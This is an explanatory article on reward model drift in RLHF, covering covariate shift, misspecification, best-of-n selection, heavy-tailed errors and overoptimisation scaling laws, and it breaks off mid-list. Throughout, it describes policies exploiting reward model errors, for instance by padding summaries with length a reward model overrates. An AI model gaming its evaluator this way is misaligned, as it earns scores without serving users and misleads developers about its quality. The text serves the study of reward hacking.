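# Reward model drift and exploitation: what can be guaranteed when evaluators are updated during alignment training

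## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to drift?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of language model training that usually follows text prediction and the imitation of human-written examples. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

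Reward models are used because human judgement is slow and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games with human feedback on less than 1% of the interactions. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a backflip. For the rest of the interactions, training relied on a reward model's predictions of human judgement. A reward model drifts when its predictions fit human judgement well at one point in training and badly at another.

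### One round of training

For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a model already trained on human-written summaries. For each post, they collected candidate summaries from several sources, including the model in training, the starting model and the original poster. A labeller then picked the better of two candidates.

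The researchers trained the reward model on a collection of such choices. It was a copy of the starting model with a new output layer that returns a score. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, generated summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable. The process can then repeat with summaries from the new policy. Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

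OpenAI applied the same loop to general instructions in its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the contractors could produce many comparisons from a modest amount of reading.

People often disagree about which response is better. In the Reddit project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model therefore has to predict how likely a person is to prefer one response to another. The usual way to turn scores into such probabilities is much older than language models.

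### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

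Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the model scores $y_1$ higher than $y_2$ by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller picks $y_1$ and 1.31 when the labeller picks $y_2$. In the second case, fitting pulls the two scores together or reverses their order.

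The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the data cannot determine their overall level. Scores of 3 and 2 imply the same preference as scores of 103 and 102. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Doubling every score does change the predictions, turning the 73% into 88%. Developers set the level by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its labellers' demonstrations.

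The free constant matters when a developer replaces one reward model with another. If the average training score rises from 2 to 5 on the day of the replacement, the responses may be no better. Comparing scores across the two models requires a common zero for each prompt, which a single overall average does not provide. It is safer to compare the differences in score between responses to the same prompt.

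The formula also assumes that all labellers have the same underlying preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the fitted scores. To allow for labelling errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however far apart the two scores are.

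### What training maximises

A policy that simply chased the highest score could end up writing responses unlike anything the reward model had learned from. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a fixed starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

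Here $D$ is the collection of prompts and π is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The inner average is the average score of the policy's own responses. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the fixed model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

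Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. For each prompt, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of a response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to all of a prompt's scores. A smaller β makes differences between scores matter more. If one response scores 1 point higher than another and β is 0.5, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7. If β is 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A point that the reward model awarded by mistake raises the odds by the same factor as a point that the response deserves.

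### Proxy, true and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The true reward is the quality that the score stands for, which nobody observes directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given response. With a learned reward model, the level of that gap is arbitrary, for the reason just given, so only its variation among responses to the same prompt is meaningful. Training favours the responses that the proxy overrates. When the proxy reward rises through such errors and the true reward does not, the policy is exploiting the evaluator, which researchers also call reward hacking.

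Experiments on exploitation need a measure of the true reward, but asking people about every response at every stage of training costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of those pairs and trained policies against the proxies. This let them follow both rewards throughout training and find the point of overoptimisation, where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

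The method makes the true reward computable by replacing human judges with a gold reward model. The gold model's scores don't vary from day to day, as people's can, and its labels in this set-up contain no noise. It also belongs to the same family of models as the proxies it is used to evaluate, so the proxies may share its errors. We don't yet know how well the numerical results of such experiments apply to human judges.

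### Three things called drift

Drift is a change in how well an evaluator's scores match human judgement, and writers use the word for three quite different events. (An evaluator is whatever supplies the training score: a reward model, a language model acting as judge, a set of written penalties, or some mixture.)

Sometimes the policy's outputs change while the reward model's parameters stay fixed. Suppose the labelled summaries were all short, and labellers usually preferred the longer of two because it covered more of the story. A reward model fitted to those choices may well learn to reward length. The policy then writes longer and longer summaries, and the score keeps rising even after the extra words become padding. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states formally that if a reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly,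 the best fit on the starting policy's responses is generally no longer the best fit once the policy has changed, even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

The outputs can shift without doing damage, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a fixed judge through 100 training steps and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so on average the judge never scored answers too high. The test was mild, because the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters and many answers gave training almost no signal. In 57% of the groups of eight, the answers were either all right or all wrong.

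In other cases an update changes the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues refitted their reward model while the policy was training, and they chose their learning algorithm partly because it can handle a changing reward. A more recent system, *AMARIS* (2026), rewrites a list of scoring rules during training, based on a report on the latest batch of responses. It keeps one set of rules fixed, and its instructions include a warning that drastic changes can destabilise a policy that is learning well. If a new rule deducts 2 points for flattery, the same flattering response scores 2 points less than it did before the update. Smaller edits also count. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats prompts, thresholds and normalisation schemes as parts of the reward function, to be kept under version control along with the model. Updates are normally intended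 to bring the scores closer to human judgement, and they may do so.

The human standard can change as well. The InstructGPT team asked its labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A full and competent answer to a dangerous request could therefore win its comparison under the training instructions but lose it under the evaluation instructions. A reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly would be wrong about such cases by the standard the team said it really cared about. A new pool of labellers or a revised policy on what the model may discuss can have the same effect.

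These events need different remedies. When the policy's outputs have shifted, the old labels are still correct but cover responses unlike the ones the policy now writes, so the developer needs judgements of current responses or has to hold the policy closer to the reference. When an update has changed the evaluator, the developer should keep the old version and test both versions against human labels on the same responses. When the standard has changed, the old labels are out of date, and refitting the reward model on them only makes it better at predicting outdated judgements.

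A developer can usually tell these cases apart by having people rejudge old pairs of responses and having the evaluator rescore them. If people judge the old pairs differently now, the standard has changed. If the scores differ by more than a shift in their overall level, the evaluator has changed. If the judgments and scores are the same as before and the mismatch appears only on new responses, the outputs have changed. Judges agree about 75% of the time, so one reversed judgment doesn't show that the standard has changed, and the developer has to compare many pairs. More than one of these changes can happen at once.

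### Where learned evaluators remain in use

Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and programming came from training without a reward model of this kind. Instead, a program checks the final answer against a reference, or runs the code against test cases, and the result is the reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, was trained with checkable rewards in the initial stage, while preference-based learning was reserved for the final stages to improve the model's language skills. Checkable rewards are proxies too, because, as Wang and colleagues note, a check of the final answer passes a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

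Learned evaluators are still used mainly where no reference answer exists, as in open conversation, advice and long reports. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured what they contribute there by training one base model repeatedly on 5,000 prompts, varying the prompts and the reward separately. On questions with reference answers from several subjects, mostly science and engineering, replacing the automatic checker with a reward model raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality, from 35.1% to 47.8%. Using chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 61.2%. Scores on a standard mathematics test hardly depended on the choice of prompts and reward. The chat-trained model scored 79.2%, and a model trained on mathematics with a checker scored 79.8%. A language model judged the conversations, so the AlpacaEval gains are only indirect evidence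 of what people would prefer.

Learned evaluators are also being used again in subjects where answers look checkable. A rule-based checker can fail to match two correct mathematical expressions written in different forms, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a strong model as the verifier mattered most on such data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model, describes a probably typical mixture of evaluators. Rules check logic, code and instruction following, models verify answers in science and mathematics, a generative reward model compares free-form responses with a fixed reference, and a language model grades research reports against a rubric.

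*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by replacing reward models that output only a score. For tasks that are hard to verify, it uses a model that evaluates responses using rubrics and a small set of human annotations. This judge is the policy itself, which learns to judge and to answer together. By the developers' own assessment, the resulting scores are highly robust. Because the policy and the evaluator are the same network, training changes the outputs and the evaluator at the same time.

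## Why does a reward model become less accurate as the policy changes?

A reward model can lose accuracy as the policy trains, even if neither its parameters nor people's judgements change. The developer fits the reward model to comparisons between the starting policy's responses, and training then moves the policy towards responses that were rare or missing in those comparisons. This is called covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. Here an input is a prompt with a pair of responses, and the right answer is the probability that a person prefers one response to the other.

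Covariate shift does no lasting harm to a model that can represent the true relation exactly, because ordinary fitting recovers that relation with enough data. It causes problems when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, trace this distinction to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Fitting a misspecified model selects the parameters that do best on the inputs in the data, but different parameters would do better on other inputs.

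### An example with length

Suppose that length alone determines how good a summary is. Write $x$ for the length in hundreds of words, and let the true reward be

$$r^*(x) = 4x - x^2.$$

The reward rises to 4 at 200 words and falls after that. Let the reward model be a straight line, $r(x) = ax$, where the slope $a$ is the only parameter to fit. A straight line can't rise and then fall, so the model is misspecified.

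For two summaries of lengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the true difference in reward is $(x_1 - x_2)(4 - x_1 - x_2)$, and the model's predicted difference is $a(x_1 - x_2)$. The best slope $a$ is therefore close to the average of $4 - x_1 - x_2$ over the labelled pairs. If the starting policy writes summaries with lengths spread evenly between 50 and 150 words, the two lengths, in hundreds of words, add up to 2 on average, so the best slope is about 2. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that slope more precise. The model ranks all of these pairs correctly, because the longer summary is always better and the model always ranks it higher.

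True reward peaks at 200 words, but this model's score keeps rising with length, so training against it pushes the policy towards longer summaries. The model ranks half of the pairs correctly when lengths run from 150 to 250 words, and none when they run from 250 to 350. It scores a 300-word summary 4 points above a 100-word one and so predicts that 98% of people would choose the longer, although both have a true reward of 3 and people would split evenly. If the developer had instead collected labels between 250 and 350 words, the best slope would have been about −2, which also misses the peak and would have made the model just as wrong about short summaries.

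Testing the reward model on held-out pairs from the original comparisons, as is usual, would not reveal this problem. The model would still rank every pair correctly, however long the policy's summaries had become. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough, because the model also has to be reliable on the outputs that optimisation pushes the policy towards.

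### The general argument

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama follow the same problem through the whole training loop. Let θ stand for the reward model's parameters and Θ for the set of values they can take. The loss on the responses of a policy π is

$$L_\pi(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

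where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and the rejected response in a pair that π produced.

The developer has labels only for responses from the reference policy. As the number of labels grows, the loss of the fitted parameters approaches the loss of θ°, the parameters in Θ that minimise $L_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$. The paper proves this for a bounded loss and a suitably limited class of models. It assumes that no parameters in Θ match human judgement exactly, so θ° is only the best approximation to that judgement available in Θ on the reference policy's responses.

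After some updates the policy has become $\pi_i$, and the reward model now has to score the responses of $\pi_i$. The best parameters for that task, θ*, minimise $L_{\pi_i}$. It follows from this definition that

$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*).$$

The two sides are equal when $\pi_i$ is the reference policy, which is typically true only at the first update. An estimate is consistent if it approaches its target as the data grow. Here more data bring the fit closer to θ° instead of the target θ*, so the estimate is inconsistent.

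The error then passes into the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. To estimate this gradient, the algorithm samples responses from $\pi_i$ and compares each one's score with the average for its prompt. It makes responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable. If the scores come from θ°, the estimate generally converges to a different direction from the one θ* would give, and sampling more responses does not correct this. Ackermann et al. conclude that RLHF may fail to reach the optimal policy even with unlimited labels and training.

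In the length example, the reward model's slope is 2. While the policy's summaries average about 150 words, the best slope for them is about 1, so the reward model's estimate is too high but still pushes the policy in the right direction. Once the average passes 200 words, the best slope turns negative, and the reward model pushes the policy away from the optimum.

The argument gives no estimate of how large the error is or how soon it matters. "Optimal" here also means best according to θ*, which is a compromise fitted to one policy's responses. In the example, θ* is 2 while the policy still writes about 100 words, and the policy that scores best under that slope would write endlessly long responses. Replacing θ° with θ* therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. The paper acknowledges that its own remedy has this limitation. That remedy, importance weighting, reweights the old labels to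 match the current policy's responses.

Ackermann and colleagues showed this decline in a small experiment. The policy chose points in a square, the true reward was a surface with many peaks, and the reward model was a neural network with a single hidden layer of four units. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs, drawn from the current policy, that the reward model and the true reward ranked the same way. Accuracy was good at first and fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward improved and then got worse. But four units are very few for a surface with many peaks, so the setup more or less guaranteed that the reward model would be misspecified.

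### Are large reward models misspecified?

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that modern networks are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. For models that do contain the truth, they prove under some regularity conditions that ordinary fitting on the old data is the best possible method, up to a constant factor. With $n$ labels, the error on the new distribution is of the order of

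$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_{\mathrm{new}}\, I_{\mathrm{old}}^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

The Fisher information matrices $I_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $I_{\mathrm{new}}$ measure how much information a label from each distribution provides about the parameters. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here the trace equals the number of parameters if the distribution doesn't shift, and it grows when the new distribution depends on parameters that the old data barely determine.

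In the length example, adding a squared term to the reward model, so that $r(x) = ax + bx^2$, lets it represent the true reward. With enough labels on summaries of 50 to 150 words, the model will then learn that the reward peaks at 200 words, even though no labelled summary was that long. But for summaries of 250 to 350 words, the trace is about 100 times as large as it would be without the shift, so the developer would need roughly 100 times as many labels as if people had compared the long summaries directly.

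Flexible models can be misspecified too. Gogolashvili and colleagues give the example of a model that can represent only smooth functions when the true function has jumps. Human judgement may well have jumps, since one wrong dose can ruin an otherwise excellent medical answer. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that when the model is misspecified, ordinary kernel ridge regression, a flexible curve-fitting method, converges to the best approximation on the training inputs, which generally differs from the best approximation on the test inputs. They also accept that a larger model can come closer to the truth and so be less affected by a shift.

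One source of misspecification lies in the Bradley-Terry formula itself, so a larger network can't remove it. Suppose half of the labellers score three responses at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half have no preference. Labellers will choose the first response over the second 69% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. A single set of scores that matches those two figures predicts that they will choose the first over the third 83% of the time, but the actual figure is 74%. The scores that fit best overall depend on how often each pair appears in the data, which changes as the policy changes.

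Researchers have to measure how much accuracy a particular reward model loses. In the training runs of *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, one judge stayed well calibrated on the policy's changing answers. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability it gave and how often answers were right, was 0.074. A more conventional judge built on the same network had an error of 0.141. Neither was calibrated on those answers. Both judged correctness, though, which may be easier to represent than the preferences of a varied group of people.

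### Too few labels, and features that only seemed to matter

A reward model that could represent human judgement accurately may still be wrong about responses that rarely appear in its training data. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's summaries is longer than 250 words. Among 100,000 labelled pairs, about 200 will contain such a summary, and probably none will contain two. The labels then provide very little evidence about how people choose between long summaries, so the model's scores for them depend heavily on chance and on how it extrapolates.

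More labels of the old kind would fix this problem, since ten times as many pairs would include about 2,000 with a long summary. But rarer responses require more labels. Some responses that the trained policy favours are so improbable under the starting policy that in practice no labelling budget would be large enough to include one, even though a language model gives every possible response some positive probability. Theorems about fixed reward models account for this through coverage, a measure of how well the labelled data represent the current policy's responses.

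A third cause is a feature that happened to correlate with quality in the data, as length did in the earlier example of padded summaries. Suppose the number of facts in each labelled summary is exactly proportional to its length, and people care only about the facts. Let the reward model be $w_1 \times \text{length} + w_2 \times \text{facts}$, with both quantities scaled to be equal in the labelled data. The labels then determine only the sum of the two weights, so a model that puts all the weight on length fits the data as well as the correct model, which gives length a weight of zero.

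*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake "reward confusion". It gives a similar example from CoinRun, a video game used to test learning agents, in which the coin was always on the right, so agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found three tasks in which preference learning often produced a reward that looked close to the true one on the training data but led to the wrong behaviour when optimised. Irrelevant features made this much more likely, and noisy labels made the learned rewards generalise worse. Removing features that had no causal effect on the reward eliminated some of the failures.

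If a feature such as summary length matches quality perfectly in the old data, more labels of the same kind won't help the reward model distinguish them, since every new label fits both explanations. More labels will eventually help if the longer summary contains no extra facts in, say, one pair out of fifty, but such informative pairs will be scarce.

So more labels on the starting policy's responses reliably fix only a shortage of labels. They help with a misleading feature only when some of those responses break the pattern, and they cannot fix misspecification. A developer who has some labels on current responses can check for misspecification by refitting the model on the old and new labels together. If the cause was a shortage or a misleading feature, one model can fit both sets well. If the model is misspecified, improving its fit on the new labels may worsen its fit on the old ones.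 In the length example, combining equal numbers of pairs from the short and long ranges gives a slope of zero, which is wrong for both. A poor joint fit doesn't prove misspecification, because training a large network can fail for other reasons.

### Measuring the change during training

In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025), Dou, Liu and colleagues tracked how much a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt differed as the policy changed. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an openly released language model. They picked 1,000 training prompts at random, had the current policy write two responses to each, and recorded the difference between the two scores. They repeated this during training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF.

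The variance of the score differences fell, and after training the reward model gave nearly the same score to both responses for most prompts. The absolute differences, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, clustered between 0 and 0.2. Dou and colleagues concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to distinguish between responses from the shifted policy.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the responses had also become more alike. The paper reports a combined measure of similarity in wording and meaning, where higher values mean less variety. On harmlessness prompts, it rose from 0.07 for the starting model to 0.47 for the model trained with ordinary PPO. It also rose from 0.04 to 0.29 on helpfulness prompts and from 0.06 to 0.36 on summaries. Even a perfect judge would give similar scores to similar responses, so people would have to compare the same pairs to separate the two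 effects.

A wide spread of scores isn't a sign of accuracy either. In the length example, the scores are spread just as widely for summaries of 250 to 350 words as for those of 50 to 150 words, so monitoring only the spread would not reveal that the reward model ranks every pair of the longer summaries in the wrong order.

As a remedy, Dou and colleagues propose MetaRM, which updates the reward model using unlabeled responses from the current policy. At each step, the method temporarily adjusts the reward model's parameters to push apart its scores for several responses to the same prompt. It then uses the adjusted parameters to calculate a change that would improve the fit to the original human comparisons, and applies that change to the parameters from before the adjustment. According to their analysis, this gives more influence to the old comparisons that also help distinguish the new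 responses.

Human judges compared responses to 100 prompts per task without knowing which model wrote each response. Against ordinary PPO, the MetaRM policy won 58% of the comparisons and lost 18% on harmlessness, won 67% and lost 5% on helpfulness, and won 54% and lost 27% on summaries. The rest were ties. These figures come from the best of several rounds of MetaRM training, so the additional rounds may account for some of the advantage. On summaries, the win rate against the starting model rose to 77% in the fourth round and fell to 69% in the fifth, although with 100 prompts this drop could be chance.

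On held-out pairs from the original data, MetaRM and the ordinary reward model were about equally accurate. MetaRM widened the spread of scores on new responses, but the only evidence of which ones people prefer came from the old comparisons. In the length example, the longer summary is better in every old comparison, so reweighting those comparisons could not make the slope negative.

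## How does a policy come to exploit its reward model's errors?

Any method that favours high scores also favours responses that the reward model overrates, because overrating raises their scores. The method doesn't have to target the reward model's errors, and the effect occurs even if the reward model is right on average and the policy never changes.

### The best of a hundred

In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a response's true reward $V$ and the reward model's error $X$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward $U = V + X$ then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414.

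The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.508. With $n = 100$, the winner's proxy reward therefore averages 2.508 × 1.414, or about 3.55. Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of such a score is real, which for averages of zero reads

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

The two variances are equal here, so the 3.55 splits evenly into about 1.77 of true reward and 1.77 of error. A judge that made no errors would have picked responses with an average true reward of 2.51. The reward model's errors average zero over all the responses but are positive on average among the winners. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item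 is worth.

Under these assumptions, selecting from more responses still increases the true reward. The highest-scoring of 10,000 responses has an average proxy reward of about 5.45 but an average true reward of only 2.72, which is still higher than the true reward of the highest-scoring of 100.

Training with a KL penalty splits the gain in the same way. The optimal policy weights the reference policy's outputs in proportion to $e^{U/\beta}$, which raises the averages of $V$ and $X$ by $1/\beta$ each. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is $1/\beta^2$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, true reward and error both rise by 2, at a KL divergence of 4. True reward therefore grows linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, which is why researchers often plot it against that square root.

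### When a few errors are enormous

That straight line depends on how often very large errors occur. They are extremely rare under a normal distribution but more common under a heavy-tailed one, whose probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty offers little protection against errors of this kind. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

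One can build such a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving everything else in proportion. Each of those responses scores at least $t$, so the average score rises by roughly $c$ or more. For example, if the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ and $c$ is 10, then with a threshold of 1,000 the policy produces an overrated response 1% of the time, compared with one in a billion for the reference policy. The KL divergence is about 0.15. With a threshold of a million, one such response in 100,000 is enough, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.0003. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise the average score by at most 0.55.

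Almost all of this policy's responses are ones the reference policy would have written. If the true reward has a light tail, its average can't move far when the KL divergence is close to zero, so the huge score brings almost no gain in quality. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely let both the reward and the KL divergence grow, in which case true reward might still improve.

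Heavy-tailed errors can also make selecting responses by score ineffective. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, and the developer keeps only responses that score above some threshold. A modest threshold improves the average true reward. But Kwa and colleagues prove that as the threshold rises, the average falls back toward its value without selection, because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential, as with the normal distribution, and true reward has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true reward without limit.

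Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two openly released reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 above average, and the chat model was very unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A search of this kind can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

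### Errors that depend on quality

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of response quality, stronger optimisation can't make true reward fall. Experiments with reward models show that it does fall, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on response quality.

An example adapted from theirs shows how much this can matter. Let true reward follow a standard normal distribution again. Suppose the reward model scores most responses exactly right, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. At every level of quality, the errors average zero. Fewer than one response in a quadrillion deserves a score above 8, but about one in 27,000 is a middling response that gets such a score by mistake. Selecting for very high scores therefore yields middling responses, and the average true reward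 approaches 1 however hard the developer selects. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. It is 1 because, among middling responses, the better ones need a smaller error to reach the same score.)

In this example, true reward levels off. It would fall only if the highest-scoring responses were worse than those with slightly lower scores, as in the earlier length example, where the score keeps rising past 200 words while the true reward drops.

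### The curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of this fall come from the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and $R$ the gain in gold reward. They found that

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d),$$

where α and γ are constants fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for $n = 100$.

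When γ is zero, both formulas give the straight line of the normal example. The γ term bends the line down. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mainly to responses outside the range of the reward model's training data, because independent noise like that in the normal example can't produce it.

The formulas also give the point where overoptimisation begins. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. If α is 1 and γ is 0.2 for best-of-n, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, and without a KL penalty its KL divergence grew roughly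 with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for values up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller γ, and more training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

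Their result on the KL penalty raises doubts about the standard practice of using one. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had no higher gold reward than policies trained without one. The penalty acted like stopping the training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, widening the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

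The exact numbers in these curves are now mostly of historical interest, since they describe GPT-3 models on one collection of prompts, but later researchers have found similar behaviour in other settings. Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models with 44 million parameters on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, which had itself learned from human preferences. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs gold reward rose and then fell as $n$ grew, and in others it fell from the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extends the question to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

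The main recent revision concerns the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it held for best-of-n and for policies reweighted by their scores.

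While $K$ is small, this is the same square-root growth that Gao and colleagues found early in optimisation. Beyond a point set by the number of comparisons, increasing $K$ brings no further gain. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 22%. The formula levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, so it is a better guide to when further optimisation stops helping than to how much damage it can do.

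### How often can true reward turn?

If true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as optimisation strengthens, a developer can find the best stopping point by checking a few strengths. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem to this effect for methods that draw responses from a fixed reference policy and select among them by score. In what follows, $u$ is a response's proxy-score percentile among the reference policy's responses, expressed from 0 to 1, so the reference policy's own responses have values of $u$ spread evenly over that range.

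The theorem makes three assumptions:

- For any two strengths of selection, the ratio of the stronger method's density to the weaker one's rises strictly with $u$.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to the strength is continuous in $u$ and rises strictly with it.
- True reward is bounded and, after adding a constant if necessary, never negative.

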